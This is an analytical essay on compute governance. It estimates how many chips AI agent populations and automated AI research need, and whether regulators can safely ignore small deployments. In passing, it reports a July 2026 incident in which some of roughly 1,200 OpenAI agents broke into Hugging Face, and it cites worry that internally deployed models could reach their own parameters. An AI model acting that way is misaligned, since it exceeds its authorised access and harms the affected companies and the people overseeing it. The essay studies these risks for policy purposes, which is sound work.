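# Whether dangerous uses of AI inference need datacenter-scale deployment

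## The argument and three meanings of "concentrated"

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence through the specialised chips on which it runs. Governments already do some of this. The United States, for instance, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Most proposals in the field aim at training, in which a model learns from data, because training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for months. A smaller body of work covers inference, the use of a finished model, and some of it would have regulators monitor only very large collections of chips. The reasoning is that the worst uses of a model need many chips, whereas one person misusing a model needs few. Examples of the worst uses are running a huge population of AI agents (models that run in a loop with tools to carry out a task over many steps), automating AI research, and producing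 training data in bulk.

A few large operators are comparatively easy to monitor, and rules that apply only to them don't burden ordinary computer users. But if a handful of chips is enough to cause grave harm, such rules will miss it. Much also depends on what "concentrated" means, because a large number of chips need not be in one place or have one owner.

### What inference is and why it takes chips

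Inference means running a trained model to produce output. A language model reads text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and writes its answer one token at a time. To choose each token, the computer combines numbers representing the text so far with the model's parameters, the billions of values set during training. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that AI chips suit this work because each contains many small processors that perform one simple operation on a whole array of numbers in a single step.

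A model's parameters have to be in the chips' own fast memory while it runs. A large model does not fit on one chip, so operators split it across several, which pass intermediate results to one another over fast links. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) guessed that a single copy of a trained model needs "perhaps only a few dozen chips", far fewer than its training took, but they said that serving a model in high demand takes thousands. They also said that inference already used most of the world's AI computing when they wrote, citing estimates by Amazon's cloud division (90 per cent of its workload), Nvidia (80 to 90 per cent) and Google (60 per cent of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021). Those figures are old and come from the companies themselves.

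One chip can serve several requests at once because reading a model from memory takes much longer than doing the arithmetic for one request. Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), after Nvidia's H100 chip. Suppose an H100 holds a model of 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, and the model uses all of them for every token. To produce one token, the chip must read 70 gigabytes from memory, which takes about 21 milliseconds at the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic, at about two operations per parameter, takes roughly 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. With a single user, the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

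Engineers get around this by batching requests, so that the chip reads the parameters once and applies them to many requests together. In this example, almost 300 requests could in theory share one read. The practical limit is lower because each request also needs its own memory for a working record of the text so far, and the parameters leave only about 10 of the chip's 80 gigabytes for these records. Large batches also slow down each user's answer.

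Batching favours operators with many users, who can keep their chips busy. Someone who runs a model alone pays more per token but can still run it. Batching also makes "a copy" an ambiguous unit, since one set of parameters in memory may serve dozens of separate conversations. The useful count for assessing danger is the number of separate streams of work, and how many one chip can run varies widely with the model and the speed of each stream.

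### The argument in four steps

The case for watching only large collections of chips runs as follows:

1. The gravest harms from a trained model grow with the number of copies running, or with the amount of work that those copies do.
2. Copies take chips, so a great many copies take a great many chips.
3. Few people or organisations control chips in bulk.
4. A regime that watches those few controllers therefore covers the gravest harms, and may ignore small deployments.

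The conclusion does not quite follow, because a harm can grow with the number of copies and still be grave when only one copy is running. A regulator can safely ignore small deployments only if harm below some threshold stays tolerable and there is some assurance that many deployments below that threshold do not add up to grave harm.

The steps come from several papers, none of which states them this plainly. Most of the material is from a February 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They argued that a model's impact tends to rise with how widely people deploy it, and that wide deployment takes a lot of computing. They also argued that governments can find, count and withhold chips far more easily than data, algorithms or finished models.

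Their evidence that few control chips in bulk covers both the makers and the operators of chips, but only the figures on operators bear directly on the claim. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced ones. Chips therefore have few makers, but a dominant maker can sell to thousands of buyers. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the rental of computing power, on which most AI developers relied. Only about 140 data centres in the world were in the same size class as the site that Microsoft built in Iowa for models like GPT-4.

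Sastry and colleagues also recommended that governments exclude small-scale computing from the scheme, mainly to protect privacy and to limit the concentration of power in the state. They estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Rules for such chips would leave nearly all computing unaffected.

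The same paper contains most of the objections. In footnotes, Sastry and colleagues concede that impact is not simply proportional to deployment, and that some users, or even single outputs, could pose much higher risks than others. In the main text, they argue that rules on deployment alone could not protect against the most severe risks. One copy of a model runs on little hardware, so regulators would struggle to find it, and thieves or the developers can spread copies widely. Some harms also do not depend on the size of the deployment. If a model designs a new pathogen, for example, the damage is done once the design circulates. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues wanted governments to regulate both the training and the use of frontier models (the most capable of their day).

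Their case for leaving small-scale computing alone therefore did not depend on its being harmless. They expected regulators to deal with a dangerous model earlier, while its developer still needed many chips to train it, and they advised society to use the chips it can govern to build defences against dangerous uses of the rest. The first protection is weak against an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run it.

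A month later, Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies put the idea into practice. They compared these companies with banks, which know their customers and report suspicious transactions. A cloud company can estimate a customer's computing budget from data it already collects for billing, by multiplying the rated speed of the rented chips by the hours of use and an assumed rate of utilisation. For inference, they reasoned, the amount of computing indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast, and if the model is capable enough to do harm, these quantities "could then be correlated with risk". This is a cautious form of the claim that harm grows with the number of copies. Companies could disregard the vast majority of jobs, and governments could waive safety rules for small customers. Heim and colleagues concluded that the method would work best against the risks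 of large-scale training and deployment, rather than against all the risks of AI.

### Where to draw the line

Neither 2024 paper specifies exactly how large a deployment must be to count. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) offer a definition in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper on how states could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. They define a collection of chips as large-scale if a single entity controls it and its combined computing power matches that of several thousand top-grade AI chips, even if the chips are in many places. They count AI development or deployment as large-scale if it uses thousands of such chips over multiple months.

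They avoided tying the line to any present-day chip, since industrial hardware may later become consumer hardware. They also thought a practical regime might set the line much higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips, because frontier development was already nearing that scale in early 2025.

The definition of deployment covers duration as well as the number of chips, so running 2,000 chips for one week doesn't meet it. A parallel definition, of large-scale compute use, is based on total computation instead, so a short burst can meet it. For example, 2,000 chips running for three months do 180,000 chip-days of work, which 100,000 similar chips could do in under two days.

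Baker and colleagues give several reasons for stopping at this line. Large-scale AI carries distinctive risks, and its size makes verification practical. To verify small uses, inspectors might have to intrude on modest computer clusters and even consumer hardware, and they would need more precise instruments. Verification in other fields often relies on random sampling and approximation, which can miss small violations. For example, if inspectors could account for the work of a site with 100,000 chips only to within 2 per cent, 2,000 chips could do undeclared work there unnoticed.

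Apart from the remark about distinctive risks, these reasons concern the cost and limits of monitoring, and they would hold even if small deployments were very dangerous. Baker and colleagues write that it is "not clear" that deploying a frontier model is dangerous only at scale. They count this among the downsides of their narrow scope, though they add that the scope also restrains government overreach. They think two of the six verification methods they examine might reach small deployments, but the others probably would not.

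Their caveat concerns the claim that harm grows with the number of copies. If a small deployment of a frontier model can do grave harm, a government has to weigh that harm against the cost of searching for it. Under the four-step argument, a government can avoid this tradeoff only where harm requires a large deployment.

### Total scale, co-location and common control

*Total scale* means that a use needs many chips, wherever they are and whoever owns them. One example is a downloaded model that a great many people run on their own machines. Phones increasingly contain chips for inference, and Sastry and colleagues doubted that any single actor could control most of that capacity.

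*Co-location* means that the chips must be close together and joined by fast links. Training a large model is the standard example. Heim and colleagues wrote that the technology of 2024 required physically co-located chips for training, because the chips work on one problem and keep exchanging partial results. Inference also requires co-location, on a much smaller scale. The chips that hold one copy of a model must be close together, but two copies that answer different questions exchange nothing and can run on different continents.

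*Common control* means that one operator, customer or state directs the chips, even if they are spread out. For example, a customer might rent servers in ten regions through one account. Control can have layers, because the customer decides what runs on the servers but the cloud company can switch them off. A customer may also divide the work among several cloud companies so that none of them sees all of it. Heim and colleagues compare this with "structuring", in which someone breaks up a bank transaction to stay below a reporting limit.

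Baker and colleagues adopt a definition based on total scale and common control, without requiring co-location. A *large aggregation* is a collection of this kind, with thousands or more high-end chips under common control, whether or not they are in the same place.

Each step of the argument draws on these meanings differently.

| Step | Kind of concentration it needs |
|---|---|
| Harm grows with the number of copies or the work they do | Total scale |
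| Copies take chips | Total scale; co-location only among the chips that share one copy |
| Few control chips in bulk | Common control |
| Watching those few is enough | Common control of the chips behind the harm; also co-location, if the watchers look for buildings or power lines |

Evidence for one kind of concentration is not necessarily evidence for another. If a billion people use a model, that shows the total scale of its use, but not who could misuse it in bulk. Sastry and colleagues write that large-scale inference requires "centralized" systems in data centres, but add in a footnote that wide deployment does not necessarily take much centrally owned computing. The statements are compatible, though the word "centralized" does little to distinguish the situations they describe. The first is about a company that serves the public from its own data centres, and the second is about a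 model that people download.

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report any computing cluster that exceeded 10^20 operations per second, had fast internal links, and stood in a single data centre. That limit is about 100,000 H100 chips, at the 990 trillion operations per second that Sastry and colleagues assume for each. The order tested for co-location, which suits a regulator worried about training. An operator with 100,000 chips split evenly among five cities would have stayed below the limit at every site, but could have run as many copies of a finished model as an operator with the same number in one building. Baker and colleagues' definition would include both operators.

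Common control of the copies does not require common control of the chips. Someone who runs agents on hacked machines, or through hundreds of accounts in false names, directs many copies without owning or openly renting chips in bulk. Even if few parties control chips in bulk, knowing who they are may not identify that person.

### Four uses to test

Agent populations fit the argument most naturally. The worry is that a very large number of agents working together could do what a few could not, such as flood public debate or attack many computer networks at once. Baker and colleagues mention "large AI disinformation farms" and deployments for cyberattack as examples of large-scale activity that nobody would discover by checking public AI products. This use seems to need total scale and some form of common control. It does not seem to need co-location beyond the chips that hold each copy.

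Automated AI research is the use of agents to do the work of AI researchers, such as proposing ideas, writing code and running experiments. The fear is that AI progress would then become too fast for anyone to oversee. This case is harder to classify because the agents need chips for inference and their experiments need chips too, and an experiment that trains a large model may again require co-located chips. The research can also take place entirely inside one company. Sastry and colleagues thought that some risks might be more severe when a company deploys a model only internally, since such a model may more easily gain access to private code and its own parameters.

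Synthetic data is training material that a model writes, including records of its own attempts at tasks. In bulk, it can help a developer build a stronger model or help a rival copy one. Much of the work divides into separate jobs whose results can be stored until needed, so it seems to require a large total amount of inference, which an operator could spread across places and time. A slow operation with few chips might produce as much as a fast one with many, which matters for any rule that counts the chips in use at one moment.

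Individual misuse is harm by one person or a small group using a few copies of a model, for example to get help with a pathogen or to break into a computer system. The argument excludes this use as small, and the doubts of Sastry and colleagues and of Baker and colleagues apply most strongly to it. Such misuse can happen on small or large hardware. A person who runs an open-weight model at home needs no data centre, but someone who misuses a commercial chatbot is using a tiny fraction of a very large aggregation, shared with many legitimate customers. In the second case, a regulator could know the site's owner, location and chip count and still have no sign of the misuse.

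## Calculations of how many chips an agent population needs

Setting a size below which deployments do not matter requires an estimate of how many agents one chip can run. A workforce of 10,000 agents needs a data centre if each chip runs one agent, but only a few server racks if each chip runs a hundred. Most published estimates start from a company's whole stock of chips and calculate how many agents it could run, but the same figures can be used to calculate how many chips a given number of agents needs.

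### From tokens to a workforce

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems can do AI research as well as experts, at about the running cost of today's systems, a single frontier developer's chips could sustain a workforce equal to at least millions of top human researchers.

In a supplement, they estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 (ten trillion) tokens a day, and divide this by the number of tokens that correspond to a researcher-day, the work an expert does in eight hours. They take that number from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which its makers compared models with human experts. Models wrote an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours.

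10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

Chan and colleagues thought the number of tokens per researcher-day might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. At 5 × 10^6 tokens the workforce falls to 2 million, and at 5 × 10^4 it rises to 200 million.

This calculation measures capacity. OpenAI would have to take the chips from its customers to use them this way, and current models cannot do everything a researcher does. The RE-Bench figure also counts how much the models wrote in the time allowed, whether or not they matched the experts. Chan and colleagues therefore have to assume that a future system will do expert work with a similar number of tokens.

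The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch estimated OpenAI's output in two ways. One used press reports to put the company's stock at about 1.1 million H100e, with roughly 44 per cent (480,000 H100e) devoted to inference. Epoch assumed that these chips achieve 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed, which gives about 10^25 operations a day. It guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter. The chips could then write roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

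Epoch's other estimate started from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. Epoch assumed an average of 4,000 tokens per message and added 25% for software developers who use the models directly, which came to about 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion, which Chan and colleagues round down to 10^13.

Epoch first assumed that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives 80 million workers. It then looked at software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million tokens for eight hours of work, which gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining the approaches, Epoch estimated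 a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The two estimates are of the same order of magnitude, but they share a method and much of their data, so their agreement is weak evidence. Epoch also reported an estimate from an older method that compares chips with the computing power of a human brain. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's chips would equal only about 100,000 workers. Epoch considered both approaches highly uncertain.

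### The same sum for a given number of chips

Epoch's chip and token counts are for the same company at the same time, so dividing tokens by chips gives a rate per chip. Nineteen trillion tokens a day from 480,000 H100e is about 40 million tokens per H100e per day, or 460 a second. At 5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day, one H100e does about 80 researcher-days of work every day.

Twenty-seven agents running at once are enough to do the work of 80 people. A model that writes 5 × 10^5 tokens in eight hours writes about 17 a second, and an agent that keeps up this pace around the clock completes three researcher-days in a day. The table scales both the number of people and the number of agents in proportion to the number of chips. Its last column uses the same tenfold margin as Chan and colleagues.

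| Chips (H100e) | Agents running at once | Researcher-days of work per day | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 80 | 8 to 800 |
| 16 | 430 | 1,300 | 130 to 13,000 |
| 1,000 | 27,000 | 80,000 | 8,000 to 800,000 |
| 100,000 | 2.7 million | 8 million | 800,000 to 80 million |

On these figures, an operator with 1,000 chips could run a workforce of 80,000 while staying below Baker and colleagues' threshold of several thousand chips. Epoch put the combined staff of the frontier AI companies, including non-researchers, at around 10,000. A workforce of that size would need about 125 H100e at the central rate and 1,250 at the most pessimistic rate.

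The proportions are least reliable for small deployments. A large model takes several chips, so the first row gives only an average share of a big fleet. Sixteen H100s have a combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would leave 280 gigabytes, or about 0.65 gigabytes for each of 430 agents. The working record of an agent well into a long task can take several gigabytes, so a small operator would have to run fewer agents at a time or keep moving their records in and out of slower storage.

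*Compute as People*, an undated post on caseymilkweed's personal Substack, makes a rougher estimate of about half an hour of H100 time for each hour of expert labour, on tasks that models could already solve. It combines RE-Bench's conversion of human labour into tokens with the prices that AI companies charge and the cost of running an H100. That equals six researcher-days per chip per day, which is one-thirteenth of the central figure above and slightly below the bottom of the range. The method probably overstates the chips needed because prices include the seller's margin, but it does count the text that models read as well as the text they write.

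### What output counts leave out

The amount of text a model reads matters more for agents than for chatbots. At each step, an agent reads its instructions and everything that has happened so far, takes an action such as running a program, and then reads the whole history again with the result added. To avoid repeating the computation, the operator caches the model's working record of the earlier text and loads it at each step. Loading a cached token uses little computing capacity compared with writing a new one, but an agent loads a very large number of cached tokens.

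In Gao and Xiao's *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), agents rebuilt the data for 324 finance papers where necessary, reproduced each paper's main result and re-estimated it under a median of 192 alternative sets of choices per paper. In a sample of ten runs, the median paper took 1.29 million output tokens and 126 million tokens in total, including cache reads, so an estimate that counts only output leaves out 99 per cent of the tokens.

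The load on the chips is far less than 98 times that of the output alone, though, because tokens differ so much in the computation they need. List prices give a rough idea of the differences. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test of agents on an archive of scanned financial records, lists the prices for Claude Opus 5.5, the model that wrote most of the text in Gao and Xiao's runs. Reading a token from the cache costs a hundredth as much as generating one, and storing a new token in the cache costs a quarter as much as generating one. If all the other tokens in the median finance run were cache reads, they would roughly double the load. If about 6 per cent of them were cache writes, as in *TreasuryQA Bench*, and the rest were reads, the load would be a little over three times that of the output alone.

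The same weighting works for other projects that report their tokens by type. The last column of the table converts all of a project's tokens into the number of output tokens that would cost the same, then divides that by the number of output tokens the project actually produced.

| Work | Output tokens | Cache reads | Total load compared with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with Kimi K3 | 2.5 to 3.6% of all tokens | 90 to 94% of all tokens | about 2 times |
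| One attempt at a question on financial records | 16,100 | 2.3 million | 5 times |
| A 400-page mathematical paper and its website | 8.6 million | 4.1 billion | 9 times |
| One analysis of brain-imaging data | 0.89 million | 180 million | 11 times |

The coding figures come from *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), the mathematical project from *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), and the brain-imaging analysis from *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026). In the last three rows, cache writes account for a large part of the extra load, even though there are far more cache reads.

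Dividing the central rate by these ratios leaves between 7 and 40 researcher-days per H100e per day. The correction is crude, because sellers set prices for commercial reasons as well as to cover costs, and Epoch's token count already includes some of the reading ChatGPT does to process what its users type. Still, even with the largest correction, 1,000 H100e would do the work of over 7,000 researchers. Chan and colleagues mention a July 2026 incident involving roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, some of which broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the corrected rates, that many agents writing at 17 tokens a second would need roughly 90 to 500 H100e.

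### How much a day's work takes

The other doubtful input is the number of tokens that replace a day of human work, which can be checked against the finance and brain-imaging projects. Gao and Xiao cite human teams who spent an average of 13 active days reproducing a published article and testing its robustness. Over the same number of days, Gao and Xiao's agents would have produced about 100,000 of their 1.29 million output tokens a day, and the daily load would be two or three times that with reading included. The brain-imaging analysis cost about $140 at list prices, and a collaborator guessed that it had saved about three months of work. If three months means 60 working days, the daily load, including reading, was about 160,000 output-token equivalents.

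Both figures are below the 5 × 10^5 of Chan and colleagues, even after the correction for reading. The original calculation included too little reading and too much writing, and on this kind of work the two errors roughly cancel out. Both comparisons are loose, however. The human teams had the original authors' data and code, whereas Gao and Xiao's agents had to rebuild the data for most papers, and they reproduced only 42 per cent of the main results that claimed an effect in a given direction. The three months are one person's estimate after the fact. People also tend to publish accounts of projects in which agents did well.

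Harder tasks may require more chips. GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks varied tenfold between tasks that all take a person an hour. Token use also varies between models. On the same questions in *TreasuryQA Bench*, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote an average of 6,000 tokens per attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 16,100 and Gemini 4 Argon 34,400. If an agent succeeds once in five attempts, each success takes five attempts, plus the work of finding out which one worked. Epoch points out that current systems cannot do some tasks that people can, however much inference they use.

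### Thinking harder at deployment or in training

Developers can also increase the tokens per task on purpose, because many models give better answers when they reason longer. The philosopher Toby Ord considered how this affects populations of agents in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He found that the effect depends on whether developers use the extra inference during deployment or during training.

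If each task uses more inference at deployment, a given stock of chips can do fewer tasks. With a hundred times as much inference per task, the same chips can do 1 per cent as many. The figures in the earlier table would fall to 80,000 researcher-days a day for 100,000 H100e and 800 for 1,000, and sixteen chips would do the work of 13 people. By Ord's rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in inference improves a model's performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training computation, so a hundredfold increase is equivalent to using about 25 times as much computation in pre-training.

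When more of the computation happens in deployment, small operators are at a disadvantage, because someone who downloads or steals a model's parameters still has to pay for inference each time they run the model. Ord therefore expected open-weight models to become less useful and less dangerous. He also noted that governments would find it harder to track frontier models by monitoring the largest data centres.

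By the arithmetic above, sixteen H100e produce about 640 million tokens a day, and a small operator could use them all on a single problem instead of dividing them among hundreds of agents. Ord worried that someone might scale up inference by an extreme factor, such as 100,000, for a handful of important tasks. The main obstacle when he wrote was that performance levelled off, so a model could not make good use of most of the extra computation. He added that developers were raising those limits quickly. OpenAI's o3 had recently made use of 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model.

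Developers can run inference during training so that users don't have to run it later. Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play the board game Go. The program ran its neural network thousands of times per move to search through possible continuations, which made it much stronger than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict what the version with search would do, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days, the version with search had a rating of 5,185, and the network alone had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

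Ord thought that developers might do something similar with language models, although he was unsure it would work. They would let a model think at length, train a successor to give the same answers directly, and repeat the process. The successor would be more capable but cost no more to run, so each agent would need the same number of chips, though a single developer would use a great deal of inference beforehand. A regulator who monitors large aggregations of chips might notice the training, but once the parameters are outside the developer's control, small groups of chips can run the new model at the same cost as the earlier one.

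In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that users pay for inference with every use, but says the burden may not last because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls so fast.

### Falling prices and a fixed number of chips

Estimates differ on how fast the price of a given level of AI performance falls, and much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the level, and 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. It cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not persist. A newer Epoch report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, summarised on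 Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games and estimates a 13-fold fall a year since 2023.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower fall in price. Zhu used the list prices of hundreds of models and a single scale of capability to estimate the monthly price of constant quality, rather than following the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. The price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, and other defensible treatments of the data gave between 29 and 59 per cent. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when cheap and capable new models entered the market, and the price did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task fell at all, because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026.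 His data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so they do not refute the Epoch figure.

The price of the cheapest adequate model is more relevant to counting chips, since an operator who wants many agents would choose that model. Zhu also tracked the cheapest models above two levels of capability, but their prices fell by only 37 and 57 per cent a year, so the gap between the studies remains wide.

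The next table shows how many researcher-days of work 16 H100e could do each day at the different rates of price decline, starting from 1,300. It treats the whole fall in price as a fall in the computation per task, so its figures are upper limits. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, as Chan and colleagues note of the earlier Epoch figures, and cheaper chips do not make an H100e do more work.

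| Yearly fall in price | Researcher-days a day on 16 H100e after two years | Years until 16 H100e match 1,000 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (Zhu) | 3,600 | 8 |
| 5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, low) | 32,000 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, high) | 130,000 | 1.8 |
| 13-fold (Epoch AI) | 220,000 | 1.6 |

A threshold based on chip count would thus go out of date in two or three years or in most of a decade, depending on which rate is right. These rates all hold capability constant, but Zhu found that new frontier models tend to launch at prices close to those of the models they surpass, and the average list price of the models on sale rose slightly over the period he studied. A company that always runs the newest model on a fixed stock of chips may therefore be running better agents but no more of them than before. Falling prices matter most for harms that need a certain level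 of capability and no more, because once models reach that level, the number of chips needed to do the harm at a given scale keeps shrinking.

### Limits on parallel work

Eight million researcher-days of work done in one day would not produce what one researcher could in eight million days. Chan and colleagues give several reasons. Additional researchers may duplicate each other's efforts, and some valuable research is hard to split up. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, and hardware speed is limited. If a tenth of a project must be done in sequence, adding agents cannot make it finish more than ten times faster. Many mediocre researchers may also be unable to replace one exceptional researcher. The figures above exclude chips used for experiments.

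Economists model the rate of progress, for a given state of the technology, as proportional to research labour raised to a power, λ (lambda). If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the rate of progress. If copies of a model get in each other's way, λ is below 1. Suppose one operator has 1,000 chips, another has 100,000, and both run the same model. The small operator advances at a hundredth of the large one's speed if λ is 1, and at a tenth if λ is 0.5. Strong limits on parallel work therefore weaken the case for ignoring small operators, at least in research, because the large operator gains much less from its extra chips.

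The estimates that Chan and colleagues use suggest the opposite. They average 1.40 across three subfields of AI research, and at that value the small operator would advance at about one six-hundredth of the speed. But those estimates use stand-ins for research labour, such as the number of people who published papers in a field. Chan and colleagues also warn that such models may not hold for extremely large amounts of labour, and cite a July 2026 paper by Trammell on how far research can proceed in parallel. Taken literally, the equations imply that infinite labour would yield infinite progress in a finite time.

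Many of the uses of agent populations that people fear avoid this problem because the agents don't have to wait for one another. If each agent writes to a different voter or probes a different company's network, a thousand agents can do close to a thousand times the work of one. For those uses, the scale of the harm grows almost in proportion to the number of agents a chip can sustain, until the operator runs out of targets.

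## Automated AI research: economic models and measured runs

Unlike an agent that writes to voters, an agent that does AI research needs chips for experiments as well as to run itself, because it has to train or test a model to find out whether an idea works. The agents alone seem to need relatively few chips, since even at the lowest corrected rate 1,000 H100e would do the work of thousands of researchers. If automated research needs many thousands of chips, the experiments are more likely to be the reason.

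The number of chips AI research needs depends partly on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Economists have tried to estimate how well it can from what AI companies spend. In 2026, several groups also had agents do AI research and published what it cost.

### Trading labour against compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat research effort as a mix of two inputs. K is the computing power that goes into experiments, and L is research labour, which people or AI agents can supply. Research effort, F, is

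F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, and σ (sigma) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so more researchers can make up for fewer experiments, for instance by designing them better or trying ideas at small scale first. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and additional researchers eventually add little because they are waiting for chips. If σ is exactly 1, the formula reduces to K^γ × L^(1−γ).

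The table shows what happens when labour grows 100-fold and compute stays the same, if the two inputs start out equal and have equal weight.

| σ | Research effort after the rise in labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | none |
| 1 | 10 times | none |
| 0.89 | 7 times | about 300 times |
| 0.5 | just under 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |

A value slightly below 1 still leaves a great deal of room. Compute becomes a hard limit only when σ is well below 1.

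Whitfill and Wu asked whether better software alone could set off runaway progress. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher, which then find better algorithms. In their model, the rate of improvement is proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where A is the quality of the algorithms, φ (phi) describes whether each advance makes the next one easier or harder, and λ is the exponent for parallel work from the previous calculations.

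Runaway growth requires φ + λ to exceed 1 if σ is above 1, and φ alone to exceed 1 if σ is below 1. If φ were above 1, a fixed human staff could have caused runaway growth without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. Chan and colleagues average historical estimates to get a φ of about −0.01 and a λ of 1.40. These sum to 1.39, so runaway growth is possible only if σ is above 1. But Whitfill and Wu cap λ at 1, which would lower the sum to at most 0.99, just below the threshold.

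The formula has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles research effort. Once agents do all the research labour, chips supply both inputs, and an operator with a hundredth of the chips has a hundredth of the research effort whatever σ is. But σ determines how much the operator gains when agents need less compute to run. If better software lets the same chips run 100 times as many agents, and the operator keeps the same split of chips between agents and experiments, its research effort rises 35-fold at a σ of 2.58 but only doubles at 0.5.

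### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations, each covering one year's spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how companies respond when compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2 per cent more compute per employee, σ is 2.

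Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and companies bought far more of it per employee. Under Whitfill and Wu's baseline model, this is evidence that companies were replacing labour with cheap compute, and the estimate of σ is 2.58.

The alternative model counts experiments instead of raw computing power. It assumes that researchers need to test ideas on models close in size to the company's largest, so the same amount of computing allows fewer useful experiments as those models grow. Such experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of computing fell. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, which suggests that researchers could not do without the experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The formula does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If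 σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Companies may have bought more compute because it was cheap, as in one model, or because each experiment needed more of it, as in the other. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the models. The baseline rests on somewhat better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should have left σ about the same.

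They repeated both estimates in several ways:

| Data or method | σ, baseline | σ, large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

In one of Whitfill and Wu's checks, the baseline estimate falls to 0.89, which is below 1 and so in the range for complements, though its margin of error nearly reaches 1. The baseline's main conclusion therefore depends on how they price compute, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout.

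The weakest input is research compute, which they could not observe. They took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that their alternative estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. The categories may not match exactly, but nine to one is far from one to three. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would, and there is little public data on whether it changed.

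### Whether experiments must grow with frontier models

Chan and colleagues consider the disagreement unresolved. They read the limited data as suggesting that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but they do not know whether experiments do. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scale, but in some cases they already extrapolate from very small models to large ones, and more research might produce better methods of extrapolation.

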